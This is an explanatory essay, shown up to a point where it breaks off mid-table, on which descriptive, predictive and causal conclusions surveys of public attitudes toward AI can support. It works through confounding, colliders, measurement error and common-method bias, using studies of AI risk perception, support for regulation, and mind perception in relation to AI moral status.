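# What causal conclusions survey studies of public attitudes toward AI can support

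## What do surveys of AI attitudes measure, and what makes a conclusion causal?

Surveys of public attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) ask samples of people what they believe about AI systems, how they feel about them, and what they want governments and companies to do. Academics, polling organisations and think tanks run them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies published between 2011 and 2025 and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys. Another 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what respondents read before they answer. An ordinary survey is cross-sectional, which means it measures every variable once, at about the same time, in the same people.

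Some of these studies also try to explain people's opinions. Some researchers measure perceived risk (how likely or how harmful a respondent rates AI's bad effects) alongside support for policies such as regulation, and often conclude that fear of AI makes people want regulation. Others measure mind perception (how much thought or feeling a respondent attributes to an AI) alongside moral consideration (how much a respondent thinks an AI's treatment matters for its own sake), and usually conclude that people grant an AI moral status because they see a mind in it. For example, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) names mind perception among the "key drivers of moral attitudes and behaviors".

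Both conclusions are plausible, but they are claims about what would happen if people's beliefs changed. A cross-sectional survey questions each person only once, so its data include differences in belief between people but no changes in anyone's beliefs.

### From answers to an index

Perceived risk and mind perception are constructs, which *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) defines as abstract characteristics that researchers cannot observe directly and have to measure through questions. The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis and colleagues run, has questions for both lines of research, and researchers have also used it to study trust, perceived risk and regulation.

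In the main 2023 wave, 1,169 US adults rated from 0 to 100 how far current AIs have certain mental faculties. The average was 67.1 for thinking analytically and 36.5 for having feelings. 58.7% of respondents agreed that robots and AIs may be harmful to "me personally", and 74.7% agreed that they may be harmful to "future generations of people". For moral consideration, which Anthis and colleagues call moral concern, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much concern they thought they should have for each of 11 kinds of AI. Exact digital copies of human brains had the highest mean (3.43) and AI video game characters had the lowest (2.46), while AI personal assistants had a mean of 3.02.

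Researchers usually combine such items into an index by averaging each person's answers. Someone who marks 4 for companion robots, 3 for personal assistants and 2 for game characters scores 3 on those three items. The 11 item means in the AIMS survey average 2.95, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. Averaging makes the measurement more reliable, because one misread question matters less among 11 answers than it would alone, but it doesn't remove an error that affects every answer. If some respondents habitually mark high numbers, they will score high on both mind perception and moral consideration, and the two indexes will correlate partly for that reason.

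### Four kinds of conclusion

People can draw conclusions of very different strength from the same survey answers. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2021 survey of 3,524 US adults and 425 students in an online master's programme in computing. The questions included whether AI would benefit the respondent and society, and whether the respondent supported its use. The table restates one of the findings in four forms.

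| Kind of conclusion | Question | The finding in that form |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | How many people think this? | 44.8% of the US adults thought AI would benefit society. |
| Predictive | Who thinks this? | Adults who saw more benefit in AI were more likely to support its use. |
| Causal | What would change it? | Persuading adults that AI is beneficial would raise their support for its use. |
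| Mechanistic | By what route? | Education raises support for AI use partly by leading people to see more benefit in AI. |

A descriptive conclusion requires a sample that resembles the population and a question that people understand. A predictive conclusion also requires the pattern to hold in new respondents, but it doesn't require an explanation of the pattern. A company could use the pattern to find likely customers even if people first came to like AI and then decided that it must be good for society. If the causal conclusion is true, that reverse order can't fully explain the pattern. The causal conclusion is about the effect of an intervention, such as persuading people that AI benefits society, but the survey didn't try to persuade anyone. A mechanistic conclusion requires even more evidence because it combines two causal claims, that education changes perceived benefit and that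 perceived benefit changes support.

### Defining a causal effect

Statisticians define causal effects precisely using potential outcomes. For a respondent who rates support for AI regulation from 1 to 5, Y(1) is the rating they would give if they thought AI highly risky, and Y(0) is the rating they would give at the same moment if they thought it fairly safe. The effect of perceived risk on this person's support is Y(1) − Y(0). No one can observe this difference, because the person holds only one of the two beliefs when answering.

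Four invented respondents show what this does to a survey. The second to fourth columns hold what only an all-knowing observer could see.

| Respondent | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect | Actual belief | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | risky | 5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | risky | 5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | safe | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | safe | 3 |

The average effect is 0.5 points. The researcher, who has only the last two columns, compares an average of 5 among those who think AI risky with an average of 2.5 among those who think it safe, and finds a difference of 2.5, five times too large. The extra 2 points come from the Y(0) column. A and B would have wanted more regulation than C and D even if all four had thought AI safe. In general:

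observed difference = average effect among those who hold the belief + gap in Y(0) between the groups

A larger sample measures the left-hand side more precisely but does not change the gap. This is a problem of identification, which is the question of whether a study's design and assumptions would determine the value of a causal effect if the data were unlimited.

Randomisation addresses the gap. Suppose a researcher could make two of the four, picked at random, think AI risky and the other two think it safe. Across the six possible pairs, the difference between the groups would range from −1.5 to 2.5 and average exactly 0.5. With thousands of respondents, lopsided draws become rare, so the two groups start out with nearly the same average Y(0). The researcher still learns only the average effect, not the effect on any one person.

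Researchers cannot randomly assign beliefs about AI risk, but they can randomly assign people to read a text about it instead. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* (Rohrer, 2018) discusses the same substitution in research on social class, where experimenters asked people to compare themselves with those at the top or bottom of the social ladder. The effect of making that comparison is well identified, but how it relates to the effect of being born rich is a separate question.

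### Causal diagrams

Without randomisation, a causal conclusion rests on assumptions, which can be written down in a causal diagram. The diagram consists of variables joined by arrows, each standing for the assumption that changing the variable at its tail would change the variable at its head. Rohrer shows that even complicated diagrams break down into three small patterns, and each of them appears in AI surveys.

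**A confounder** is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Party loyalty is a candidate:

expecting AI to harm jobs ← party → wanting more regulation

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July. Among Democrats, 66% expected AI to have a negative effect on employment and 80% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 50% and 58% of Republicans. In a hypothetical sample with equal numbers from each party, where the two opinions are unrelated within either party, about 71% of those who expect a negative effect on employment would still want more regulation, against about 67% of the rest, because the first group contains more Democrats. This four-point gap is small, so party alone could not produce a strong correlation. But general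 distrust of companies, news habits and temperament may also be common causes of both opinions, and many surveys measure them poorly or not at all.

Researchers can adjust for the confounder, for instance by comparing Democrats with Democrats and Republicans with Republicans. This works to the extent that they have thought of the confounder and measured it well. An error-prone measure leaves part of the false association in place.

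**A mediator** is a variable that the first cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome:

news of an AI accident → perceived risk → wanting more regulation

Here the correlation between seeing the news and supporting regulation reflects a real effect. The total effect of the news is the average change in support that it would cause through all routes together, and the indirect effect is the part that runs through perceived risk. A researcher who wants the total effect should not adjust for perceived risk, because comparing equally worried people who did and did not see the news leaves out the indirect effect.

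Controlling for a variable is therefore right if it is a confounder and wrong if it is a mediator, but researchers cannot tell from the data which it is. In both of these diagrams, the outer variables correlate, and the correlation vanishes once the researcher holds the middle variable fixed. The diagrams differ in the direction of one arrow, which researchers have to determine from knowledge of the subject or from a different study design.

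**A collider** is a common effect of two variables:

worry about AI → finishing an AI survey ← frequent use of AI

Adjusting for a collider, or selecting on it, can create an association that was not there before. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, half the people worry about AI and half use it often, and the two are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 250 people. Suppose also that 80% of those who worry, use AI often or do both finish a long questionnaire about AI, compared with 20% of those who do neither. The completed questionnaires then come from 400 frequent users, half of whom worry, and 250 other people, four fifths of whom worry. Frequent users are therefore less likely to worry than other people in the sample, though not in the population.

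Decisions about data quality can raise the same problem. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues kept inattentive respondents in their main analysis because attention is correlated with age, gender and education, and dropping people could bias the results. They repeated the analysis without those respondents and found only minor differences. Anthis and colleagues instead excluded anyone who failed an attention check midway through the questionnaire.

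### Causal claims in ordinary verbs

Survey researchers rarely write "X causes Y", but they use other verbs that can suggest it. In the study by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, values and perceptions "govern" attitudes in the title and "drive" them in the abstract. One research question is how these factors "influence" attitudes, and the results section alternates between "impact" and "predicted". In statistics, saying that one variable predicts another means only that knowing the first helps in guessing the second. Readers are unlikely to take it that way when the same paragraph says that other factors drive or influence attitudes.

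The authors' verbs match their method, a structural equation model (SEM). This is a set of regressions that researchers estimate together and usually draw as boxes and arrows, assuming the directions of the arrows. The authors fitted the model only to data from the US adults because the student sample was too small. Arrows ran from demographic traits and four cultural values (individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology) to perceived benefit and to support for using AI, managing it carefully and regulating it. Arrows also ran from perceived benefit to support. The authors state that they assumed there were no effects in the reverse direction.

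The study gives a fair argument that cultural values influence attitudes toward AI and not the reverse, since such values draw on a lifetime of experience and AI was hardly prominent enough in 2021 to reshape them. Respondents also answered the questions about values before any mention of AI. The claim that perceived benefit increases support has weaker backing, since people may well decide that a technology is beneficial because they already like it.

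The fit of the model cannot show whether benefit or support comes first. The authors removed the six paths from benefit to support and found that a standard index of fit, on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.903 to 0.882. They read this and related checks as mild evidence for those paths. But the comparison tests only whether benefit and support are still associated after the model accounts for values and demographics. Reversing all six paths would produce exactly the same fit, because the model allows free correlation between the two benefit measures and among the three support measures. The authors warn that equivalent models with different paths can reproduce the same data, and that the main evidence for their own model is theoretical.

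Researchers tend to neglect that warning when they make recommendations. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues found that perceived benefit had little connection with support for regulation, and they cautioned that greater public awareness of AI's impacts might not change attitudes to governance much. This is a tentative forecast about the effect of an intervention, and it follows from the survey only if the assumed causal relationships are correct.

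Rohrer doesn't think softer language would help. Researchers who write about "links" and "associations" usually have a causal question in mind, and readers draw the causal conclusion anyway. It is more useful to look at the advice an author bases on the result. If that advice makes sense only when changing X changes Y, the claim is causal, however it is worded.

### What the surveys do well

A legislator who wants to know whether an AI bill would be popular does not need a causal conclusion, and neither does a researcher tracking how public concern develops as the technology spreads. Dreksler and colleagues list several such uses of surveys, including monitoring effects of AI on people that are hard to measure in other ways and giving the public a voice in decisions about AI.

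Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 38% in December 2022, rose to 52% by the following summer and has barely changed since. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In the 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose in the same survey from 49% to 61% in about four months.

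The same polls support predictions. The parties differ by 22 points on both the pace of AI and regulation. The difference by AI use is smaller, with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month wanting more regulation, compared with 63% of heavy users. A campaign could use these figures to plan its canvassing without knowing why the groups differ.

Descriptive results also have weaknesses, mainly their dependence on question wording. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup (2026) that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Over the same year, Pew's figure for concern rose from 50% to 52%. The two series lead to different conclusions about whether opinion soured that year.

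Headline percentages also cannot show that one attitude explains another. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released at the end of September, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. These figures do not even show that concerned people were more likely to support the standards. If all of the remaining 27% supported them, support among the concerned would be only about 81%. If all of the concerned supported them, support among the rest would be about 48%. Telling which case is closer to the truth requires each respondent's answers, and even a strong correlation in those answers would not establish that the concern produced the support.

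## Does perceived risk make people support AI regulation?

*Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) addresses this question with answers from 1,099 US adults, who completed a supplement to the AIMS survey between May and July 2023. The study reports that the data support two of its hypotheses, that "perceived AI risks increase the support of softer AI regulation" and that they also increase support for stronger regulation.

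People who saw more risk in AI were much more likely to favour slowing or banning it. There are at least three possible explanations other than perceived risk increasing support for these measures. People may dislike technology in general, they may report more risk because they already oppose AI, or their answering habits may affect every item.

### The items and the regressions

Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings into indexes.

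| Index | Statements | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | AI is likely to cause human extinction; AIs may harm me, people in the USA, future generations | 4.56 |
| Slowing AI ("softer") | I support public campaigns to slow AI; I support government regulation that slows it; I oppose such regulation (reversed) | 4.79 |
| Banning advanced AI ("stronger") | I support bans on smarter-than-human AI, on data centres large enough to train it, and on AI sentience | 4.71 |

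Perceived risk correlates at 0.60 with support for slowing AI and at 0.64 with support for bans. Neither measure of support covers milder rules such as safety testing, so the results are about restricting AI's development, not regulation in general.

The researchers then ran regressions in three steps. They began with demographic traits, political orientation and exposure to AI, which explained 8% of the variance in support for slowing AI and 6% of the variance in support for bans. They added trust in government, AI companies and AI itself in the second step, and perceived risk in the third. The table gives standardised coefficients from the second and third steps.

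| Predictor | Slowing, step 2 | Slowing, step 3 | Bans, step 2 | Bans, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (index) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |
| Variance explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

If two people match on every other predictor but one scores a standard deviation higher on perceived risk, the model predicts that this person will score 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI. On the original scales, that is a little under half a point of support for each point of perceived risk.

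At each step the researchers estimated the equations for the two outcomes together, a method called seemingly unrelated regression. This is in effect a very simple SEM with arrows from trust and risk to policy support, but estimating the equations together doesn't test whether those arrows are correct. Because both equations contain the same predictors, the coefficients are the same as in two separate regressions.

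The authors acknowledge that they could not test causal relationships with these data and would need experiments to do so. They still conclude that public support for safety regulation "depends on trust and risk perceptions".

### Dislike of technology

Someone who dislikes new technology may expect harm from AI and also want less of it, without either opinion affecting the other. For this dislike alone to produce a correlation of 0.60 between perceived risk and support for slowing AI, it would have to correlate at about 0.77 with each, because 0.77 × 0.77 is roughly 0.60. Few single confounders are that strong, but several weaker ones can together produce the same correlation.

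The survey cannot test this explanation directly. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, published the full questionnaire, and it has no question about technology in general. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, by contrast, did measure scepticism about technology. The closest substitute in the 2025 regressions is trust in AI, which averages agreement with statements such as "I trust chatbots". It correlates at −0.43 with perceived risk and at −0.46 with support for slowing AI. These figures are enough to work out what happens to the coefficient of perceived risk when trust in AI is the only control:

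(0.60 − 0.43 × 0.46) / (1 − 0.43²) ≈ 0.49

This equals the coefficient in the full model, so the other controls make almost no difference on balance. If distrust of AI reflects a dislike people had before they formed any view of its risks, 0.49 is a better estimate than 0.60. But people may distrust AI because they think it is dangerous. Trust would then be a mediator, and 0.49 would leave out part of the effect.

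### Which kinds of trust to hold constant

The same choice can reverse the sign of a result. According to the study's abstract, "individuals with higher trust in government favor regulation". But on the most direct measure, a single question about how much respondents trust governments as one part of the AI system, people with more trust were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) or bans (−0.20). The study's main measure, a three-item index that also covers whether governments have the power to regulate AI, is almost unrelated to either outcome (−0.05 and −0.01).

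The coefficients are positive only when the regression also includes trust in companies and in AI. They are then 0.23 and 0.20 for the two outcomes with the index, and 0.09 for both with the single question. Anyone can reproduce this reversal from the published correlations. In the next table, the second to fourth rows are calculated from those correlations, and the last two are the study's own regression results.

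| Held constant | Coefficient of trust in government (single question) on support for slowing AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.28 |
| Trust in companies | 0.00 |
| Trust in AI | 0.01 |
| Trust in companies and in AI | 0.11 |
| Both, plus demographics, politics and exposure to AI | 0.09 |
| All of these, plus perceived risk | 0.08 |

People who trust governments usually also trust companies (correlation 0.68) and AI (0.62), and people who trust companies and AI see less need to slow AI down. This is why the raw correlation between trust in governments and support for slowing AI is negative. Among people with equal trust in companies and AI, those who trust governments more are slightly more in favour of slowing AI.

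Both −0.28 and 0.09 correctly describe the sample. Which is closer to the effect of trusting government depends on why the three kinds of trust are correlated.

| Trust in companies and AI is… | For example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| a confounder | Good experiences with AI lead people to trust it, and therefore both to trust the government's handling of it and to want fewer limits. | Hold it constant. 0.09 is closer. |
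| a mediator | People who trust the government assume that it keeps companies in check, so they trust companies and see less need for a slowdown. | Leave it out to get the total effect. −0.28 is closer. |
| a consequence of policy views | People who want a slowdown lose trust in companies that resist one. | Leave it out. Holding it constant creates bias. |

The bias in the last row arises because trust in companies may be a collider. Suppose that trusting the government raises people's trust in companies and that wanting a slowdown lowers it. If two people trust companies equally but one trusts the government far more, something must have lowered that person's trust in companies, and wanting a slowdown is a likely cause. The regression would then give trust in government a positive coefficient even if that trust had no effect on policy views.

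All of these processes could operate at once, and then neither controlling for the other kinds of trust nor leaving them out would isolate the effect. Controlling for things settled before the supposed cause, such as age, is usually safer than controlling for anything the cause or the outcome may have changed. By that standard, the study's measure of exposure to AI is a doubtful control, because people who fear AI may avoid it.

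Controls that suit one predictor may also be wrong for another. Adding perceived risk to the model changes the coefficient of trust in companies on support for bans from −0.11 to a non-significant 0.05. The paper suggests that trust in companies may matter mainly because it affects how risky AI seems. But the coefficient would also shrink if fear of AI made people distrust the companies that build it. In that case, perceived risk would be a confounder, and trust in companies might have no effect on support for bans.

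### Measurement error in both directions

A poorly measured confounder can leave a large false effect behind. Suppose that dislike of technology accounts for the entire correlation of 0.60, so that perceived risk has no effect on support. Holding a perfect measure of dislike constant would reduce the coefficient to zero. Real measures contain random error, and reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not random error. If dislike is equally related to risk and support, and its measure has reliability ρ, the remaining coefficient is:

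0.60 × (1 − ρ) / (1 − 0.60ρ)

The coefficient would still be 0.31 with a reliability of 0.7, which many researchers consider acceptable, and 0.43 with a reliability of 0.5. Either coefficient would be highly statistically significant in a sample of 1,099 people.

Random measurement error in the two main variables usually has the opposite effect, making their correlation too small. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. The study reports reliabilities of 0.88 for perceived risk and 0.77 for support for slowing AI, so the corrected correlation is 0.60 / √(0.88 × 0.77), or about 0.73. The same calculation for bans gives about 0.77. People's beliefs about risk and their policy preferences may thus be more closely related than the raw correlations suggest, but the correction doesn't show why they are related.

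### Opposition that comes first

Opposing AI may also lead people to believe it is dangerous. An illustrator who resents AI for taking commissions has a reason to agree that it may harm future generations, since that belief supports their opposition.

Adding control variables does not show whether perceived risk causes support for slowing AI or the reverse. With trust in AI held constant, the coefficient calculated from the correlations is 0.49 when perceived risk predicts support and 0.51 when support predicts perceived risk. A single survey also cannot show which came first.

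*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used an algorithm to find the connections between answers in a nationally representative German survey from 2023, instead of having researchers draw the arrows themselves. The result was a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each answer depends on other answers. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether respondents thought existing policy adequate. Such a network can help with prediction but, like an SEM, it may fit equally well with some arrows reversed. The study also presents its method as a way to find the groups "most responsive to AI policy initiatives", but how people respond to an initiative is a causal question.

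### A shared habit of answering

In the AIMS supplement, agreeing with any of the four risk items indicates more worry, and agreeing with any of the three ban items indicates more support for restriction. A habit of agreeing with every statement would therefore raise scores on both indexes. This would be common-method variance, which is variation that comes from how attitudes are measured rather than from the attitudes themselves.

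The paper checks for common method bias with Harman's one-factor test, which measures how much of the variance in all the items a single factor can account for. By convention, less than 50% is reassuring, and the result here was 37%. The paper describes the test as suggestive rather than definitive, but an example with realistic numbers shows that even this overstates the test's value.

Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2023), in *Common Method Bias*, averaged the results of seven meta-analyses from marketing, psychology, management and related fields. About 41% of the variance in a typical item came from the attitude or trait it was meant to measure, 24% came from the method, and most of the rest was random error. Suppose the 20 items behind the six indexes of trust, risk and policy support had these proportions, one answering habit produced all the method variance, and the six attitudes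 were unrelated. The habit alone would make the risk index and the slowdown index correlate at about 0.32. But a single factor would account for only about 33% of the variance, so the survey would easily pass Harman's test.

Huynh and Chin (2026) reached a similar conclusion using simulations in *Zombie Diagnostic Tests that Refuse to Die*. The test's result depended on the reliability of the items, the strength of the correlations and the number of constructs, not just on whether method variance was present. The test had never detected a problem in the information systems studies they reviewed.

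Researchers disagree more about how much these habits distort results. *Common methods variance detection in business research* (2016) used simulations to argue that method variance must be fairly high before it distorts results, and that typical levels are not a serious threat. *The biasing effect of common method variance* shows mathematically that the inflation is greatest when the true correlation is low. In the example above, the habit turns a true correlation of zero into 0.32, but raises a true correlation of about 0.52 to only 0.60. An answering habit is therefore unlikely to explain all of the AIMS result.

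The corrected figure of 0.73 is less trustworthy because a shared habit makes items look more reliable than they are and also inflates the correlation between indexes. In the example, the standard correction would raise the observed 0.60 to about 0.69, further from the true value of 0.52.

The AIMS data offer better evidence on this point than Harman's test. Two of the slowdown items are worded as opposites, one supporting government regulation that slows AI and the other opposing it. If respondents were perfectly consistent, the two average ratings would add up to 8. The actual averages, 4.90 and 3.40, add up to 8.30, so respondents leaned only slightly towards agreement overall. Individuals could still differ widely in how readily they agree, and those differences are what inflate correlations. The trust items also invite agreement, so a habit of agreeing would push their correlation with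 perceived risk upwards. That correlation is negative, which is also reassuring.

A stronger check would be to subtract each person's rating of the "oppose" item from their rating of the "support" item and correlate the difference with perceived risk. The subtraction would largely cancel out the habit of agreeing. The data are public, so anyone could do this.

Researchers can also reduce the problem when they write the questionnaire. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rated AI from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk), then said how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. A habit of agreeing cannot affect answers to the first question, although a preference for high numbers still could.

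The position of survey items also affects how strongly they correlate. Podsakoff and colleagues describe research in which items with related meanings correlated at 0.62 when they were adjacent but at 0.35 when they were at least six items apart. In Pauketat and colleagues' codebook, the extinction item is in the same series as five of the six policy items, so respondents may well have seen them close together.

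### Risk and regulation in ten European countries

A European study used a different question format and found much weaker correlations. Wilczek, Thäsler‑Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self‑regulation of AI*, analysed 7,855 people's answers to a November 2019 survey in ten countries. Respondents chose from a list of possible concerns about AI. They also picked the statement they agreed with most about how to ensure that AI is developed ethically, and 58% picked the one saying that public policy intervention is needed.

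| Concern about AI | Correlation with preferring government regulation | Odds ratio, government regulation | Odds ratio, industry self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody to complain to (accountability) | 0.08 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Unclear who is responsible (responsibility) | 0.06 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 2.09 | 0.85 |

An odds ratio of 2.09 means that the odds of preferring government regulation were about twice as high among people who picked discrimination as among otherwise similar people who did not. All three concerns were associated with a preference for government regulation, but the correlations were all well below 0.60. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because a single yes-or-no choice captures an attitude less precisely than an average of several ratings. The countries, the year and the policies also differ. Even so, the list format left less room for people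 to agree out of habit, and perceived risk was still associated with support for regulation, though more weakly.

Respondents who picked responsibility as a concern were more likely than others to choose government regulation and also more likely to choose industry self-regulation, even though they could choose only one. About 24% of respondents chose neither, so those who picked this concern may just have been more likely to have an opinion. Interest in the subject would then be a confounder. Wilczek and colleagues instead conclude that this concern can "foster" demand for either kind of regulation.

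They also proposed that the concerns come from uncertainty avoidance, a national score from 0 to 100 for how threatened members of a culture feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. With controls, each additional point was associated with 1.5% higher odds of picking accountability and 1.0% higher odds of picking responsibility. The score had no significant relationship with picking discrimination. They concluded that uncertainty avoidance is indirectly related to a preference for government regulation through the first two concerns.

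The implied effect is tiny. Ten more points of uncertainty avoidance would raise the share of people who pick accountability from 39% to about 43%, and that would raise support for government regulation by about 0.3 percentage points. Overall, the study found no significant relationship between uncertainty avoidance and support for government regulation (odds ratio 0.999).

These figures also rest on very little evidence because of the choice of controls. The regressions held constant each country's type of media system, and each of the five types contained two countries, so the regressions could compare countries only within those pairs.

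| Pair | Uncertainty avoidance scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Austria and Germany | 70 and 65 | 5 |
| Denmark and Sweden | 23 and 29 | 6 |
| Ireland and the UK | 35 and 35 | 0 |
| France and Italy | 86 and 75 | 11 |
| Czech Republic and Poland | 74 and 93 | 19 |

By a rough calculation, two thirds of the information on uncertainty avoidance comes from comparing Poland with the Czech Republic, so any other difference between those two countries could account for much of the result. The significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is because they treat the 7,855 respondents as independent, although everyone in a country has the same uncertainty-avoidance score.

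### When perceived risk goes with acceptance

*Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026) found that people in China who saw more risk in AI were slightly more willing to accept it, the opposite of what we would expect if perceived risk turned people against AI. Respondents in the nationally representative survey rated their agreement with eight statements about AI's risks and the acceptability of 11 applications, from household robots to virtual companions. Perceived risk and acceptance had a correlation of 0.11. The relationship remained positive (a coefficient of 0.055) after controlling for perceived benefits, trust and AI literacy.

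The paper offers three explanations. People who think more about AI may notice both its risks and its uses, they may expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, or they may regard risk as a normal part of technological progress. Only the first readily explains a positive relationship. The other two explain why perceived risk might not deter people, which would produce a correlation near zero.

The data give the first explanation some support, since people with higher AI literacy reported both more risk and more acceptance. The study controlled for literacy, but its literacy scale had a reliability of only 0.70, so some confounding probably remains. The positive relationship also disappeared for the least familiar applications.

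An answering habit could explain this result much more easily than the American one. With indexes of this length and reliability, two unrelated attitudes would correlate at 0.11 if one shared habit produced just 5% of the variance in each item. Perceived risk also correlated positively with three of the four kinds of trust in the study, as it would if some respondents chose high numbers throughout. The survey passed Harman's test, with the first factor explaining 21.5% of the variance, but passing doesn't rule out a habit this small.

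The analysis also excluded 3,677 of the 10,294 valid respondents because they answered "do not know" to key items. If worry and enthusiasm both affect whether someone has an opinion, excluding these people could change the correlation between worry and enthusiasm.

The Chinese finding does not contradict the American one, because a person can be willing to use medical robots and also want strict rules for them. If the Chinese finding reflects more than a habit in how people answer surveys, it is evidence against the idea that perceived risk is just another expression of disliking AI. The paper calls for studies that follow people over time and for experiments that vary how AI's risks are presented.

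## Does seeing a mind in AI lead people to grant it moral status?

The standard hypothesis is that people give moral consideration to whatever they think can feel. It draws on a 2007 study by Gray, Gray and Wegner, who found that people judge minds on two dimensions: experience, the capacity for sensations and feelings such as hunger and pain, and agency, the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself. People tended to attribute moral rights to beings they rated high on experience, and moral responsibility to those they rated high on agency. If the hypothesis holds for AI, someone who comes to believe that a chatbot can suffer should start to care how people treat it. But Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) point out in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* that the 2007 study showed only correlations.

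### Perceived minds, fairness and rights

In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) surveyed 300 Americans online and analysed the answers of the 283 who passed an attention check. Respondents rated AIs from 0 to 100 on capacities such as thinking analytically and having feelings, once for the AIs of 2021 and once for future AIs. They also answered several sets of questions about how people should treat AIs.

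| Measure | Correlation with mind seen in AIs of 2021 | Correlation with mind seen in future AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI rights policies | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Willingness to campaign for AI rights | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Excluding AIs from fair treatment | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| Money donated from a $2 bonus | −0.03 | 0.09 |

The near-zero correlations for donations are weak evidence against the hypothesis, because respondents could give to any of five organisations and most of the money went to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund.

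The main analysis examined which traits and attitudes predict these answers. Four predictors stood out, including substratism (prejudice against AIs for not being biological) and techno-animism (the belief that technology can have a spirit or life force). The table gives standardised coefficients for two of the outcomes.

| Predictor | Mind seen in future AIs | Excluding AIs from fair treatment |
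|---|---|---|
| Substratism | −0.30 | 0.48 |
| Techno-animism | 0.28 | −0.38 |
| Identifying as a science fiction fan | 0.30 | −0.36 |
| Positive emotions towards AIs | 0.19 | −0.29 |

All four predictors are associated with both outcomes, so each may confound the link between perceived mind and moral consideration. Enjoying science fiction, for instance, might lead people both to imagine minds in future AIs and to want fair treatment for them. If so, it could account for up to about 0.11 (0.30 × 0.36) of the 0.58 correlation. No single predictor explains most of the correlation, but several together might explain a good part of it.

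Pauketat and Anthis call their survey correlational and accept that respondents may have projected their feelings about AIs onto the questions about what AIs are capable of, in which case positive emotion would be a confounder. Yet they also write of the predictors' "effects" and suggest that researchers look for interventions to help people recognise AIs' capacity for experience and consider including them in the moral circle. Such interventions would increase moral consideration for AIs only if perceiving a mind changes how people think AIs should be treated.

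### A path analysis of one robot

Fortuna, Gut and Wróblewski (2023), in *Hey Robot, the Mind Is Not Enough to Join the Moral Community!*, tested the hypothesis with path analysis, a structural equation model (SEM) in which every variable is a measured score. They showed Polish speakers a photograph and description of the humanoid robot Sophia, and analysed answers from the 223 who believed that both minds and souls exist. Respondents rated whether Sophia has a mind or a soul and how much experience and agency it has, and answered questions about its moral status. The model contained three routes to moral status, and the strength of each is the product of the coefficients along it.

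| Route | Strength |
|---|---|
| has a mind → experience → moral status | 0.59 × 0.59 ≈ 0.35 |
| has a mind → agency → moral status | 0.33 × 0.20 ≈ 0.07 |
| has a soul → moral status | 0.12 |

The strongest route is the one the standard hypothesis predicts. The paper's title refers to the third route, which the researchers take as evidence that a soul matters to moral status separately from a mind. That finding depends on few people. The average answer about Sophia's soul was 1.20 on a scale from 1 to 5, so at most about 45 of the 223 respondents could have chosen anything other than "definitely not".

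The questionnaire followed the reverse order of the arrows. Respondents first answered the questions about moral status, then rated Sophia's experience and agency, and finally said whether it has a mind or a soul. This order may have affected their answers. Few people have considered whether Sophia feels pain, so someone who has just agreed that it deserves human rights may credit it with feelings to be consistent.

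The Polish model puts having a mind before perceived feeling, whereas Koban and Banks (2023) treat perceived feeling as the predictor and having a mind as the outcome. In *It feels, therefore it is*, they reanalysed six studies in which 967 people watched or interacted with a humanoid robot. With the robot's other perceived abilities held constant, each extra point of perceived emotional capacity on a seven-point scale was associated with 76% higher odds of saying that the robot had a mind. Koban and Banks say that their data fit both readings. People may notice signs of emotion and conclude that the robot has a mind, or they may quickly decide that it has one and then justify this by giving it high scores for emotion.

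### When the cause is part of the effect

Reversing cause and effect makes sense only if the two are separate things. In this research, the survey items that researchers count as causes often closely resemble the items they count as effects. The first two rows below come from the American survey and the third from the Polish one.

| Item in a predictor | Item in an outcome |
|---|---|
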